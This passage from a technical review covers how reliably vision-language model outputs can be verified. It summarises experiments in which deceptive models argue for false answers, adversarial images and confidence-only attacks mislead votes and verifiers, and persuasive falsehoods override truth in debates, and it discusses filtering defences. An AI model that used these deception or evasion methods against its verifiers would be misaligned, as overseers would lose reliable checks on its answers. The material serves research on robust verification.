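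One of the two tasks was QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about long passages, mostly stories, averaging 5,000 tokens. Wolf and colleagues used 500 questions labeled hard in the dataset. The six models before the aggregator received the passage, and the honest ones also received the right answer. Each wrote an argument for its answer without stating the answer directly. The aggregator did not receive the passage, so it had to rely on these arguments.

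There were two kinds of deceiver. A "promoter" had the same instructions as an honest model but received a wrong answer, so it argued for a falsehood without any instruction to deceive. An "opposer" also argued against the right answer and could invent evidence. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) for three sizes of aggregator, all from the Llama 3.1 family:

| Aggregator | No deceiver | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers | Four opposers |
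|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2 | 92.4 | 71.8 | 23.0 | 12.7 |
| 70 billion | 97.4 | 96.4 | 87.8 | 39.2 | 29.4 |
| 405 billion | 99.0 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 43.0 | 34.3 |

Increasing the aggregator's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters helped a lot, but increasing it further to 405 billion helped only a little. In the table, the arrangement with three opposers had two in the first layer and one in the second, and the arrangement with four had two in each layer. Without any arguments to read, the three aggregators scored 32.7%, 46.2% and 45.9%, and each did worse than this in both arrangements.

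The deceivers' position also mattered. With the 70-billion-parameter aggregator, three deceivers in the first layer lowered accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer lowered it only to 64.2%, even though the aggregator read the second layer's text directly. The second-layer deceivers had read honest arguments from the first layer, which weakened the false arguments they wrote. When they received no first-layer arguments, deceivers did more damage in the second layer than in the first.

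The largest loss from a single deceiver came in a harder version of the task, in which each model received only an excerpt of the passage. The aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 37.9% without help and 92.8% with six honest models. One opposer in the second layer, which ignored the other models' arguments, lowered the score to 44.3%. The other two second-layer models were arguing for the right answer, so a majority vote would have been right every time if all three had named the answers they were arguing for. The opposer's text influenced the aggregator far more than one vote out of three would have.

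When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceiver together with its excerpt, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the aggregator and the kind of deceiver. Losing the opposer's excerpt therefore does not explain the drop in accuracy.

The other task was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. A language model compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 38.1%, and the honest mixture with that model as aggregator scored 49.2%. Making one second-layer model (the 405-billion-parameter Llama) deceptive lowered the score to 37.9%, which erased the mixture's entire gain. On this task, larger aggregators lost about as much to one deceiver as smaller ones did, so the advantage they had on QuALITY may not extend to other tasks.

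### Filtering out the odd one

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences that don't require knowing the right answers. The simplest effective one, Cluster & Filter, converts the three texts that the aggregator would read into numerical vectors, splits them into two groups by similarity, and discards the smaller group. In the excerpt version of QuALITY with one opposer, the defences gave these results:

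| Defence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Tell the aggregator which texts are similar, but discard none | 55 |
| Run the aggregator on different subsets of the texts and take a vote | 61 |
| Run the aggregator on different subsets and filter the results by similarity | 80 |
| Cluster & Filter | 82 |
| No deceiver present | 92 |

Removing suspicious text worked much better than labelling it for the aggregator. On AlpacaEval, the two filtering methods recovered the whole loss.

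A filter like this relies on the deceiver being in the minority and its text looking different from the rest. The tests included only one deceiver at a time. If two of the three texts supported the same false answer, the filter would probably discard the honest one.

### Would a deceptive VLM do as much damage?

These experiments involved no images, and how well their results apply to a VLM system depends on its design. The aggregator in QuALITY could not check the passage, just as a text-only verifier cannot check the photograph. The results apply less to a verifier that reads images, because it could compare a false rationale with the photograph.

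The honest models in QuALITY also received the right answer, which honest VLMs would not. Some honest VLMs would therefore be wrong, and some would happen to agree with the deceiver. A single deceiver might then change the decision more easily, although accuracy without a deceiver would also be lower. The deceiver in QuALITY received a wrong answer to argue for, whereas a dishonest VLM would have to work out which answers are wrong.

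In an ordinary pipeline, every VLM receives the whole photograph. This resembles the version of QuALITY in which every model had the full passage and one opposer lowered the 70-billion-parameter aggregator's score by about 10 points. The 48-point loss occurred when each model had a different excerpt, which is closer to a system where each VLM inspects a different crop of the image. The 10-point loss is therefore the better guide to most of the systems described so far, provided that false rationales about images persuade an aggregator as effectively as false arguments about stories do.

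### One image that misleads every member

With an adversarial image, every VLM can be honest and the vote can still fail. Suppose an attack misleads every member on a share $q$ of the images, and that on the remaining images a vote of $n$ members is right with probability $V_n$. The accuracy is then

$$A = (1-q)\,V_n \le 1-q.$$

For $q = 0.2$, five members with the usual 70% accuracy give a combined accuracy of $0.8 \times 0.837 = 67.0\%$. With 101 members, $V_n$ is practically 1 and the combined accuracy is about 80%. Adding more members cannot raise it above 80%, because they all fail on the other 20% of images.

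The ceiling exists because the members share errors. If the attack instead misled each member on its own random fifth of the images, each would be right 56% of the time. Five members together would be right only 61.1% of the time, which is worse than the 67.0% with shared errors. But 101 members together would be right about 89% of the time, and accuracy would keep rising as the group grew.

An attacker can win a majority vote by misleading just enough members to change the result. Cluster & Filter would not help in that case, because the misled VLMs would form the larger group and the filter would keep their answers. How often one image can mislead enough VLMs depends on how well attacks transfer between them.

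### Does an attack on one VLM mislead another?

Images altered to mislead an open model can also mislead a commercial one. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which pictures of cats altered to mislead Florence-2, an open model, also led GPT-4V, a commercial model from 2023, to identify the cats as dogs. The test was too small to show how often this happens.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, studied why attacks often fail to transfer. They assumed an attacker who has a public vision encoder and never queries the target VLM. Such an attack fails if the altered image doesn't change the output of the target's own encoder, or if that change doesn't pass through the connector and the language model and alter the answer.

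Zhang and colleagues also compared which parts of an image different models rely on. For each model, they took the 20% of image patches with the highest importance, then divided the number of patches shared by two models by the number selected for either. This overlap was between 0.10 and 0.16 for the pairs of encoders they compared, and about 0.11 between two encoders and the VLM LLaVA. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.11, so the models agreed little more than they would by chance. LLaVA's important patches overlapped more, at 0.22, with the parts of an image that match a description of it. They report that an attack directed at those parts transferred better than earlier attacks, to both open and commercial VLMs. Low transfer in older experiments may therefore be due more to the attacks used than to the independence of the VLMs.

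The vision encoder seems to matter more than the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built four versions of LLaVA with the same language model and different encoders. CLIP is a standard encoder trained to match images with captions. FARE is a version of CLIP with further training on adversarial images, and AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had large-scale training of that kind. The table gives their accuracy on VQAv2, a standard VQA test, with images altered within a budget of 8/255:

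| Images altered against | CLIP version | FARE version | AdvXL-H version | AdvXL-G version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 75.7 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| CLIP version | 32.8 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| FARE version | 44.5 | 22.6 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| AdvXL-H version | 73.5 | 62.6 | 30.4 | 62.4 |
| AdvXL-G version | 70.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 35.3 |

The shared language model did little to help the attacks transfer. Images that cut the CLIP version's accuracy by more than half had almost no effect on the other three, so in a vote among the four, only one would have been misled.

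Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well within a family of encoders and poorly between families, but the table only partly supports this. Attacks on the FARE version badly damaged the CLIP version, but attacks on the CLIP version did not damage the FARE version. Between the two AdvXL versions, the loss was about 6 points, not much more than the 3 or 4 points the FARE version lost on the same images. Three of the four encoders had been trained to resist attacks, which probably reduced transfer, so two ordinary encoders might share more errors.

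*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the vision encoder and was effective against several VLMs, though it leaves transfer across architectures to future work. Two products with different language models may therefore fail together if they share an encoder. Someone choosing VLMs for a vote should check which encoders they use, although many commercial developers don't publish this.

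### Several encoders inside one VLM

A developer could instead put several encoders inside one VLM and hope that a robust one makes up for a fragile one. Malik and colleagues tested this by training versions of LLaVA with two encoders. These are average accuracies (in per cent) on three VQA datasets, under attacks that had full access to the model:

| Encoders | Clean images | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
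| CLIP | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| FARE | 54.7 | 32.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 53.6 | 41.3 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 57.8 | 17.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 53.9 | 32.1 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 53.2 | 41.7 |

Under attack, each pair performed about as well as its weaker encoder did alone. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised clean accuracy by 4 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 23. Captioning showed the same pattern. Under attack, AdvXL-G scored 93.2 alone and 18.1 with CLIP on a measure of similarity to human-written captions.

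*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had already reported these two captioning scores, so the newer paper is not an independent replication. *Robust-LLaVA* recommended using one highly robust encoder instead of several.

This result concerns two encoders inside one VLM, so it does not mean that a group of VLMs is only as robust as its weakest member. The language model takes features from both encoders and produces a single answer, so the robust encoder has no separate answer that could outvote the fragile one's. An attacker with full access can search for any change that alters the final output, and the easiest way to alter it is through the fragile encoder.

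Separate VLMs each produce an answer before the answers are combined. If an image misleads only the VLM with the fragile encoder, the result is one wrong candidate, which a majority vote can ignore. This protection is weaker when a language model merges the candidates, because one misleading text can affect how it uses all the others, as the opposers' texts did. Even then, the aggregator receives a sentence it can compare with other sentences, rather than corrupted visual features.

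### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Many systems use each VLM's confidence to weight its vote or to decide whether to accept its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that an attacker can change the confidence without changing the answer.

The attacker has full access to a VLM but alters only the image, by at most 8/255. The attacker tries to lower the confidence of right answers and raise the confidence of wrong ones without changing a single character of the VLM's answer.

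The experiments covered four VLMs with 2 to 12 billion parameters, three VQA datasets and seven confidence measures. Some measures used the probability of the words in the answer, and others used small classifiers trained on the VLM's internal activations. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well each confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 0 for a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

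On clean images, the median AUROC for each combination of VLM and dataset was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it was never above 0.09. An attacker who didn't know this, and used the VLM's original confidence as a guide, still pushed the AUROC down to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested this way.

Training a more robust classifier didn't solve the problem. For Gemma on POPE, a dataset about which objects are present in an image, stronger training raised the attacked AUROC from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered the clean AUROC from 0.865 to 0.629. The classifier became harder to attack largely because it had become less informative. With longer answers, the classifiers stayed above chance on two of the four VLMs, while the word probabilities failed on all four.

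For a system that accepts or rejects answers, Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, an attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For InternVL on POPE, where half of all the answers were right, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

A weighted vote could fail in a similar way. Suppose three VLMs correctly answer "no" to the question about the van, each with a confidence of 0.8, and two answer "yes", each with a confidence of 0.6. The confidences add up to 2.4 for "no" and 1.2 for "yes". If an attack lowers the first three to 0.3 and raises the other two to 0.9, the totals become 0.9 and 1.8, and the weighted vote returns "yes". A plain majority vote still returns "no", because none of the VLMs has changed its answer.

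That example requires one image to change the confidence of five VLMs in the right directions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack needs full access to the VLM and a separate search for each image, and it did not transfer between models. They did not test a weighted vote, or one image against several VLMs at once. Their AUROC also compares one VLM's scores across many questions, whereas a weighted vote compares several VLMs' scores on one question.

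Some weighting rules are vulnerable even to an attacker who can reach only one VLM. If the system treats each VLM's confidence as its probability of being right and uses the log-odds as the weight, a confidence of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.99 gives a weight of 4.60. One wrong VLM at 0.99 then outweighs five right ones at 0.7, whose weights add up to 4.24. Capping the weights would prevent this, as would basing them on each VLM's past accuracy, which the current image cannot alter.

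A separate VLM can instead score the answers, so that an attack on the answering model doesn't also corrupt the confidence score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs of an answering VLM and a separate verifier that read the question, image and answer. The verifier's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 when the attacker had no access to the verifier. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the verifier's scores, and to 0.287 with full access. A separate verifier therefore gives meaningful protection against someone who can attack only the answering VLM, but even on clean images it is a fairly weak judge of which answers are right.

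## Can a verifier that never sees the image tell which answer is right?

In the van example, a text-only verifier can test the candidates for consistency, plausibility and agreement, but it cannot see the clock. Suppose two VLMs give these rationales:

> The sign permits loading until ten. The clock's minute hand points at the eight and its hour hand is just short of the ten, so it is twenty to ten and the van may load.

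> The sign allows loading until ten. The clock's minute hand points at the four and its hour hand is just past the ten, so it is twenty past ten and the van may not load.

In each rationale, the hand positions match the stated time and the conclusion follows, so the verifier would need the photograph to tell which answer is right. If the first VLM had put the minute hand at the four and still read the time as twenty to ten, the verifier could have rejected its answer from the text alone. A text-only verifier therefore depends on wrong answers containing such inconsistencies more often than right ones do.

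*The Cost of Language* (2026) tested two models on 79 multiple-choice questions with and without the image, which gives a rough idea of how much the image matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.7% with the image and 48.1% without it, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 81.0% and 44.3%. Neither model received any rationales, so the scores without the image reflect lucky guesses and clues in the wording. The comparison is loose because the set included only questions on which the paper's own method had corrected a VLM's answer, and because the runs with and without the image used different reasoning settings. A verifier that never sees the image depends on the VLMs' arguments to close that gap, and the question is how much of it they can close.

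### Two VLMs debate and a text-only model decides

Adhikari and Lapata tested this with a debate, which works as follows:

1. Four VLMs answer every question. For each pair of VLMs, a program keeps only the questions on which their answers differ.
2. Each VLM in the pair writes a description of the image.
3. In the first round, each VLM lists visible facts that support its own answer and builds an argument from them.
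4. In the second round, each VLM reads the first round and replies to the points on which it disagrees with its opponent.
5. The text-only verifier reads all of this and gives its own answer.

In the last step, the verifier lists the facts that each VLM has claimed and rates each one low, medium or high for relevance, acceptability (whether it makes sense and fits the VLM's other claims) and credibility. It keeps only the claims rated high on all three, checks each against the same VLM's description of the image, and then chooses an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it may pick an option that neither VLM defended.

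Earlier text-only debates often assigned each debater an answer to defend, whether or not it was correct. Here each VLM defends the answer it gave on its own, so no VLM has to argue for an answer it had rejected.

One published verdict shows what these checks can and can't do. The question was whether an image contained fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. The first VLM counted two gray cars and one minivan and concluded that two is less than one. The verifier ruled against it because its description of the image covered only clouds and sky, whereas the other VLM's description matched that VLM's claims. The verifier never mentioned the arithmetic error.

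In another debate, about a map of hospital beds in US states, both VLMs contradicted themselves. The first VLM wrote that Georgia was darker than New Jersey and then, in the second round, that New Jersey was darker. The second VLM made the opposite switch. A verifier that penalises inconsistency has reason to distrust both, and it cannot check the map to see which state is darker.

The credibility rating is a weak point because the verifier is instructed to reward detail. A VLM that invents a detailed scene and repeats it when asked for a description could get full marks on every test. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the verifier with a hallucinated description.

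### How much did the debate help?

The four VLMs had about 7 billion parameters each, and the verifier was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The questions came from MME (2,374 yes/no questions on perception and reasoning), MMMU (847 questions) and MathVista (540 questions on mathematics in images).

Adhikari and Lapata compared debate with consultancy, in which a single VLM argues for its answer while the verifier asks it questions. Consultancy also lasted two rounds and used the same disagreements. The first three columns of numbers give each VLM's accuracy on the full datasets, and the last three give accuracy on the disagreements only (all in per cent):

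| VLM | MMMU | MME | MathVista | VLM alone, disagreements | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 38.4 | 70.1 | 40.0 | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-D | 41.8 | 73.2 | 56.3 | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Debate beat every VLM and consultancy. The 28.6-point gain over Molmo-O is weak evidence of the verifier's skill, because Molmo-O was the weakest of the four VLMs. When it disagreed with another VLM, the other was usually right, so a system could have gained a lot just by ignoring Molmo-O. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest VLM. When Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with another VLM, always accepting its answer would have scored 55.0%, while debate scored 60.5%.

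Counting only the questions where two models disagree also makes any gain look larger than it would across a whole dataset. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with each of its three opponents on about 37% of the questions, on average. If the averages in the table give every disagreement equal weight, its gain of 5.5 points comes to about 2 points over all questions.

When two VLMs disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so picking an answer at random would be correct half the time. On the other two datasets both can be wrong, which makes the task harder. An accuracy near 60% on the mixture is therefore better than guessing, but about two in five disputes still end with the wrong answer.

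For some pairs, always choosing the stronger VLM's answer would have been better than using the verifier. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O disagreed on 670 of the MME questions. Qwen2.5-VL was 12.8 points more accurate overall, or about 304 questions, and the whole difference must come from those 670. It was therefore right on about 487 of them, or 73%. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy fell for this pair under both protocols. Their verifier had no information about which VLM was usually more accurate, whereas a weighted vote could have used that information.

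The selection also removes every shared error. If an adversarial image leads both VLMs to the same wrong answer, they don't debate, and the verifier never receives the question. If the image misleads only one of them, they do debate, but the misled VLM may describe a false scene consistently. The experiments used no adversarial images, so they don't measure either case.

### Why two speakers may be better than one

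In consultancy, every VLM except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the verifier much more often than it was right. In debate, a VLM's win rate stayed close to its accuracy.

Part of that improvement follows from the rules of debate. When two VLMs disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one wins and exactly one is right, so their average win rate and average accuracy are both 50% however bad the verifier is. In consultancy, the VLMs argue in separate sessions, so both can win. More accurate VLMs also tended to win more debates, which is better evidence because it wouldn't happen if the verifier chose at random. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, with a lower win rate on the datasets where its accuracy was higher.

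Adhikari and Lapata didn't test the verifier on the two answers and descriptions alone or vary the number of rounds, so it is unclear how much the exchange of arguments adds to reading two independent accounts of the image.

They did test whether the verdicts were good enough to train on, by fine-tuning VLMs on the reasoning extracted from each verdict and testing them on a dataset left out of the training. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker VLM that took no part in the debates, rose from 56.0% to 62.3% overall with reasoning from debates and fell to 50.4% with reasoning from consultancy. So the debate verdicts contained some useful reasoning, although training on verdicts also means training on the wrong ones.

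A text-only experiment gives some evidence on how many rounds of debate are useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker verifier decide whether the solution was right. They scored the verifier by macro-F1, which weights its performance on right and wrong solutions equally. Debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, with no significant difference for the other two. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

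Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the verifier at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the verifier checked the critic's claims itself. They note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the second condition is a problem for a text-only verifier. Their verifiers could see the whole problem and test a critic's counterexample, whereas a verifier without the photograph has to accept or reject a claim like "the clock shows twenty to ten" without checking it.

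Elasky and colleagues also discuss earlier debates in which the judge could not read the passage in question. Those debates often helped, and the benefit shrank when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters bringing evidence to the judge. This result may not carry over to debates about images. The verifier lacks the evidence there too, but debaters in the earlier experiments could show the judge quotations from the passage, while a VLM can only describe a photograph, and its description may be wrong.

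### A persuasive falsehood against a plain truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested a verifier against deliberate falsehoods, rather than the unintentional errors of Adhikari and Lapata's VLMs, and used no images. The questions came from TruthfulQA and invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One model received the right answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully, with emotional language and no sign of doubt. A third model, the verifier, read both texts in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither side could reply to the other. All three roles used the same model family, and the experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

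The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the verifier chooses the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also introduced a version that gives more weight to confident choices. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the verifier chooses the falsehood on question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i$ be its confidence. Then

$$\text{POR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i, \qquad \text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}.$$

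The confidence $c_i$ is the verifier's own rating divided by 5, multiplied by the larger of two probabilities. These are the probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as its final words, scaled to add up to 1. In Agarwal and Khanna's example, the verifier chooses the falsehood with a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92, so $c = 0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$.

Suppose the same verifier chooses the truth on three other questions, with confidences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. It has chosen one falsehood in four, so its persuasion override rate is 25%. The confidence-weighted rate is

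$$\frac{0.736}{0.736 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6} = 0.329,$$

or 32.9%. It is higher because the verifier was most confident when it was wrong. With a confidence of only 0.2 on the wrong choice, the rate would be 11.8%. Doubling every confidence wouldn't change the result, so the measure compares confidence in wrong choices with confidence in right ones and doesn't show how confident the verifier is overall.

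For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when the texts could be 90 to 120 words long. With longer texts, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again, while Phi-4 stayed fairly steady. Phi-4, one of the larger models, also tended to keep its stated confidence high when it was wrong. Most models had a higher weighted rate on questions that TruthfulQA does not class as adversarial, so a verifier may be easy to mislead even on ordinary questions.

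It's hard to say how much of this was due to persuasive style, because the experiment has no condition in which both models write neutrally, or in which the persuasive model argues for the correct answer. TruthfulQA also consists of questions that models tend to get wrong, so a verifier might have chosen some of the false answers even without an argument for them.

The verifiers in this experiment may have known from their training that sharks get cancer, but a verifier that never sees an image can't know from training what time a clock in it shows. This suggests persuasion would work better on visual facts, though the experiment doesn't test this.

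### Debate among the verifiers

A system can also use debate later, by having several verifiers discuss the candidates before they decide. Feng, Wang and colleagues reported that this often makes judgments less robust (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, December 2025).

They collected 650 text-only questions with six answers each and had a model compare all 15 pairs of answers for each question, in both orders. A consistent verifier that prefers the first answer in one order should prefer the same answer when it comes second. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the verifier prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ when $i$ comes first, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. For $n$ answers, the instability of its judgments on a question is

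$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \ne -y_{ji}].$$

If 3 of the 15 pairs give inconsistent verdicts, the instability is 0.2. The "easy" set had answers from six models of very different ability, and the "hard" set had six answers from one model.

For the debate, Feng and colleagues used an existing system called ChatEval, in which one model plays several characters (a critic, a psychologist and a scientist) who discuss the answers. They also tested panels of three different models that judged separately and pooled their verdicts. Lower numbers are better:

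| Verifier | Instability, easy | Instability, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 0.129 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-4B in debate | 0.334 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-30B in debate | 0.261 | 0.518 |
| Best member of a stronger panel | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| Stronger panel | 0.067 | 0.245 |
| Best member of a weaker panel | 0.133 | 0.415 |
| Weaker panel | 0.116 | 0.400 |

Debate made the smaller model much less stable on both sets. It made the larger model, Qwen3-30B, less stable on the easy set and apparently more stable on the hard one, but that improvement is doubtful. It depends on an instability of 0.649 for Qwen3-30B alone on the hard set, whereas the paper's main comparison reports 0.413, and debate was less stable than that. Debate was still less stable than a single verifier when it used one round instead of two, when one of the characters was changed, or when they all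 spoke at once.

These results don't contradict Adhikari and Lapata's. The characters were copies of one model with the same information, whereas the VLMs in the multimodal debate were different models that reported what each had seen. Feng and colleagues also measured how debate affected the consistency of verdicts, and a verifier can be consistent but wrong. Across thirteen single models, instability closely tracked the error rate on questions with known answers, but they didn't report whether debate made the verdicts less accurate. If a system has several text-only verifiers, the evidence favours having them judge separately rather than discuss the answer, although the panels' gains were small.

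### Persuading models that can see the image

Text can also override an image the model can see. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) reported that one persuasive message lowered the accuracy of 11 VLMs by 48.2% on average. All 11 received the image, so the result doesn't measure how a text-only verifier performs.

The researchers began with 2,000 questions from A-OKVQA and kept the 920 that every VLM answered correctly, so each VLM started at 100% accuracy. For each question, they chose the wrong option that the VLMs had found most plausible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages supporting it. Each message repeated the claim, gave reasons for it, claimed expertise, or appealed to emotion. The messages that gave reasons, labelled "logical", misdescribed the picture. One described a bird in flight as perched with folded wings. If a VLM kept its answer,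 it received another message, up to four in total.

The table gives accuracy (in per cent) for seven of the VLMs. The middle columns show accuracy after one message of each kind, and the last shows the average over all four kinds at the end:

| VLM | Repetition | Logic | Expertise | Emotion | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
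| InternVL-3-8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

Individual models varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o resisted most reasoned falsehoods, while GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly all of them. General ability did not reliably predict resistance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly, about the same as GPT-4o, but kept only 18.3% of its right answers after four rounds. More recent VLMs may be more resistant than these.

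A system prompt telling the four commercial VLMs to examine the image carefully raised their accuracy after one message by 4 to 9 points. A text-only verifier could not follow that instruction because it has no image to examine.

The setting also differs from verification because the false message came from the user in a conversation, and no other speaker defended the right answer. GPT-4o's results suggest that some VLMs were deferring to the user, since simple insistence changed far more of its answers than reasons did. A verifier that reads the same text as one of two competing candidates might be less likely to accept it. But the drop shows that a false description can outweigh visual evidence in many VLMs, and a text-only verifier doesn't have that evidence.

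### When one side knows that it is wrong

A simple model shows why honest debates can help a text-only verifier while dishonest ones may not. Suppose two VLMs disagree on a yes/no question, and the verifier can detect only whether a rationale contradicts itself. If exactly one rationale does, the verifier rejects it. Otherwise it tosses a coin. Let $w$ be the probability that the wrong VLM contradicts itself and $r$ the probability that the right one does, independently of each other. The verifier's accuracy is then

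$$w(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - w(1-r) - r(1-w)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-r).$$

The verifier's accuracy depends on the difference between $w$ and $r$. If wrong VLMs contradict themselves 40% of the time and right ones 10% of the time, the verifier is right in 65% of disputes. Such a gap is plausible for honest errors, because a VLM that misreads one part of an image may describe the rest correctly and so give an inconsistent account.

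A VLM that knows its answer is false can prepare a consistent story. If it contradicts itself 10% of the time, like the honest VLM, the verifier's accuracy falls to 50%. If it contradicts itself only 2% of the time, accuracy falls to 46%, which is worse than chance. The same applies to any other feature the verifier rewards, such as detail or confidence, if a dishonest VLM can produce it at least as often as an honest one.

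Adhikari and Lapata's 60% suggests that a text-only verifier has a modest advantage when VLMs disagree honestly, but a deliberate falsehood could remove it. Adhikari and Lapata's VLMs never lied on purpose, and Agarwal and Khanna's debates had no images, so neither experiment shows how large the loss would be for VQA. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture of language models, deceptive members did severe damage when the aggregator could not read the passage, which also suggests that deception could mislead a verifier that cannot see the image.

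An honest opponent can still help by exposing a claim that the text disproves, such as a wrong sum or a reading that conflicts with the liar's own description, but it can't prove what the clock shows. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the verifier partial access to the image, which would help with such disputes if the verifier used it well. It may not. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found that VLM judges often favour the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image.

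## Is a verifier that sees the image harder to mislead?

A verifier that sees the image can check the clock itself, so it should be able to reject a fluent rationale that gives the wrong time. This works only if nobody has tampered with the image and the verifier actually uses it.

### Judging with and without the image

Zou and colleagues tested whether VLMs use the image when they compare two written answers. They took 7,756 pairs of answers from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench. Several smaller VLMs had made errors on the VL-RewardBench pairs. Each pair comes with a question, an image and a label showing which answer people preferred. Zou and colleagues reviewed the labels by hand and corrected those they found to be wrong.

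Six VLMs judged the pairs with the image and without it. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of five of them:

| VLM | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
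| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |

Removing the image lowered scores by about 4 points at most, and the two LLaVA models did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. This alone doesn't show that the VLMs ignored the image. If the text is enough to settle most pairs, even a verifier that uses the image well will gain little from it.

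### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues suspected that the VLMs were choosing the more informative answer, meaning the one that added more explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. To test this, they gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers, without the image, and asked which answer was more informative, whether or not it was correct. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, GPT-4o's choices matched human annotators' choices 91% and 94% of the time.

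They then divided the pairs into a set $D_I$, in which people had preferred the more informative answer, and a set $D_C$, in which people had preferred the less informative one. They treat correctness as the deciding factor in $D_C$, since something must have outweighed the extra detail. The informativeness bias is the difference in the verifier's accuracy:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}(D_I) - \text{Acc}(D_C).$$

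On MLLM-as-a-Judge the results (in per cent, with the bias in points) were:

| VLM | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
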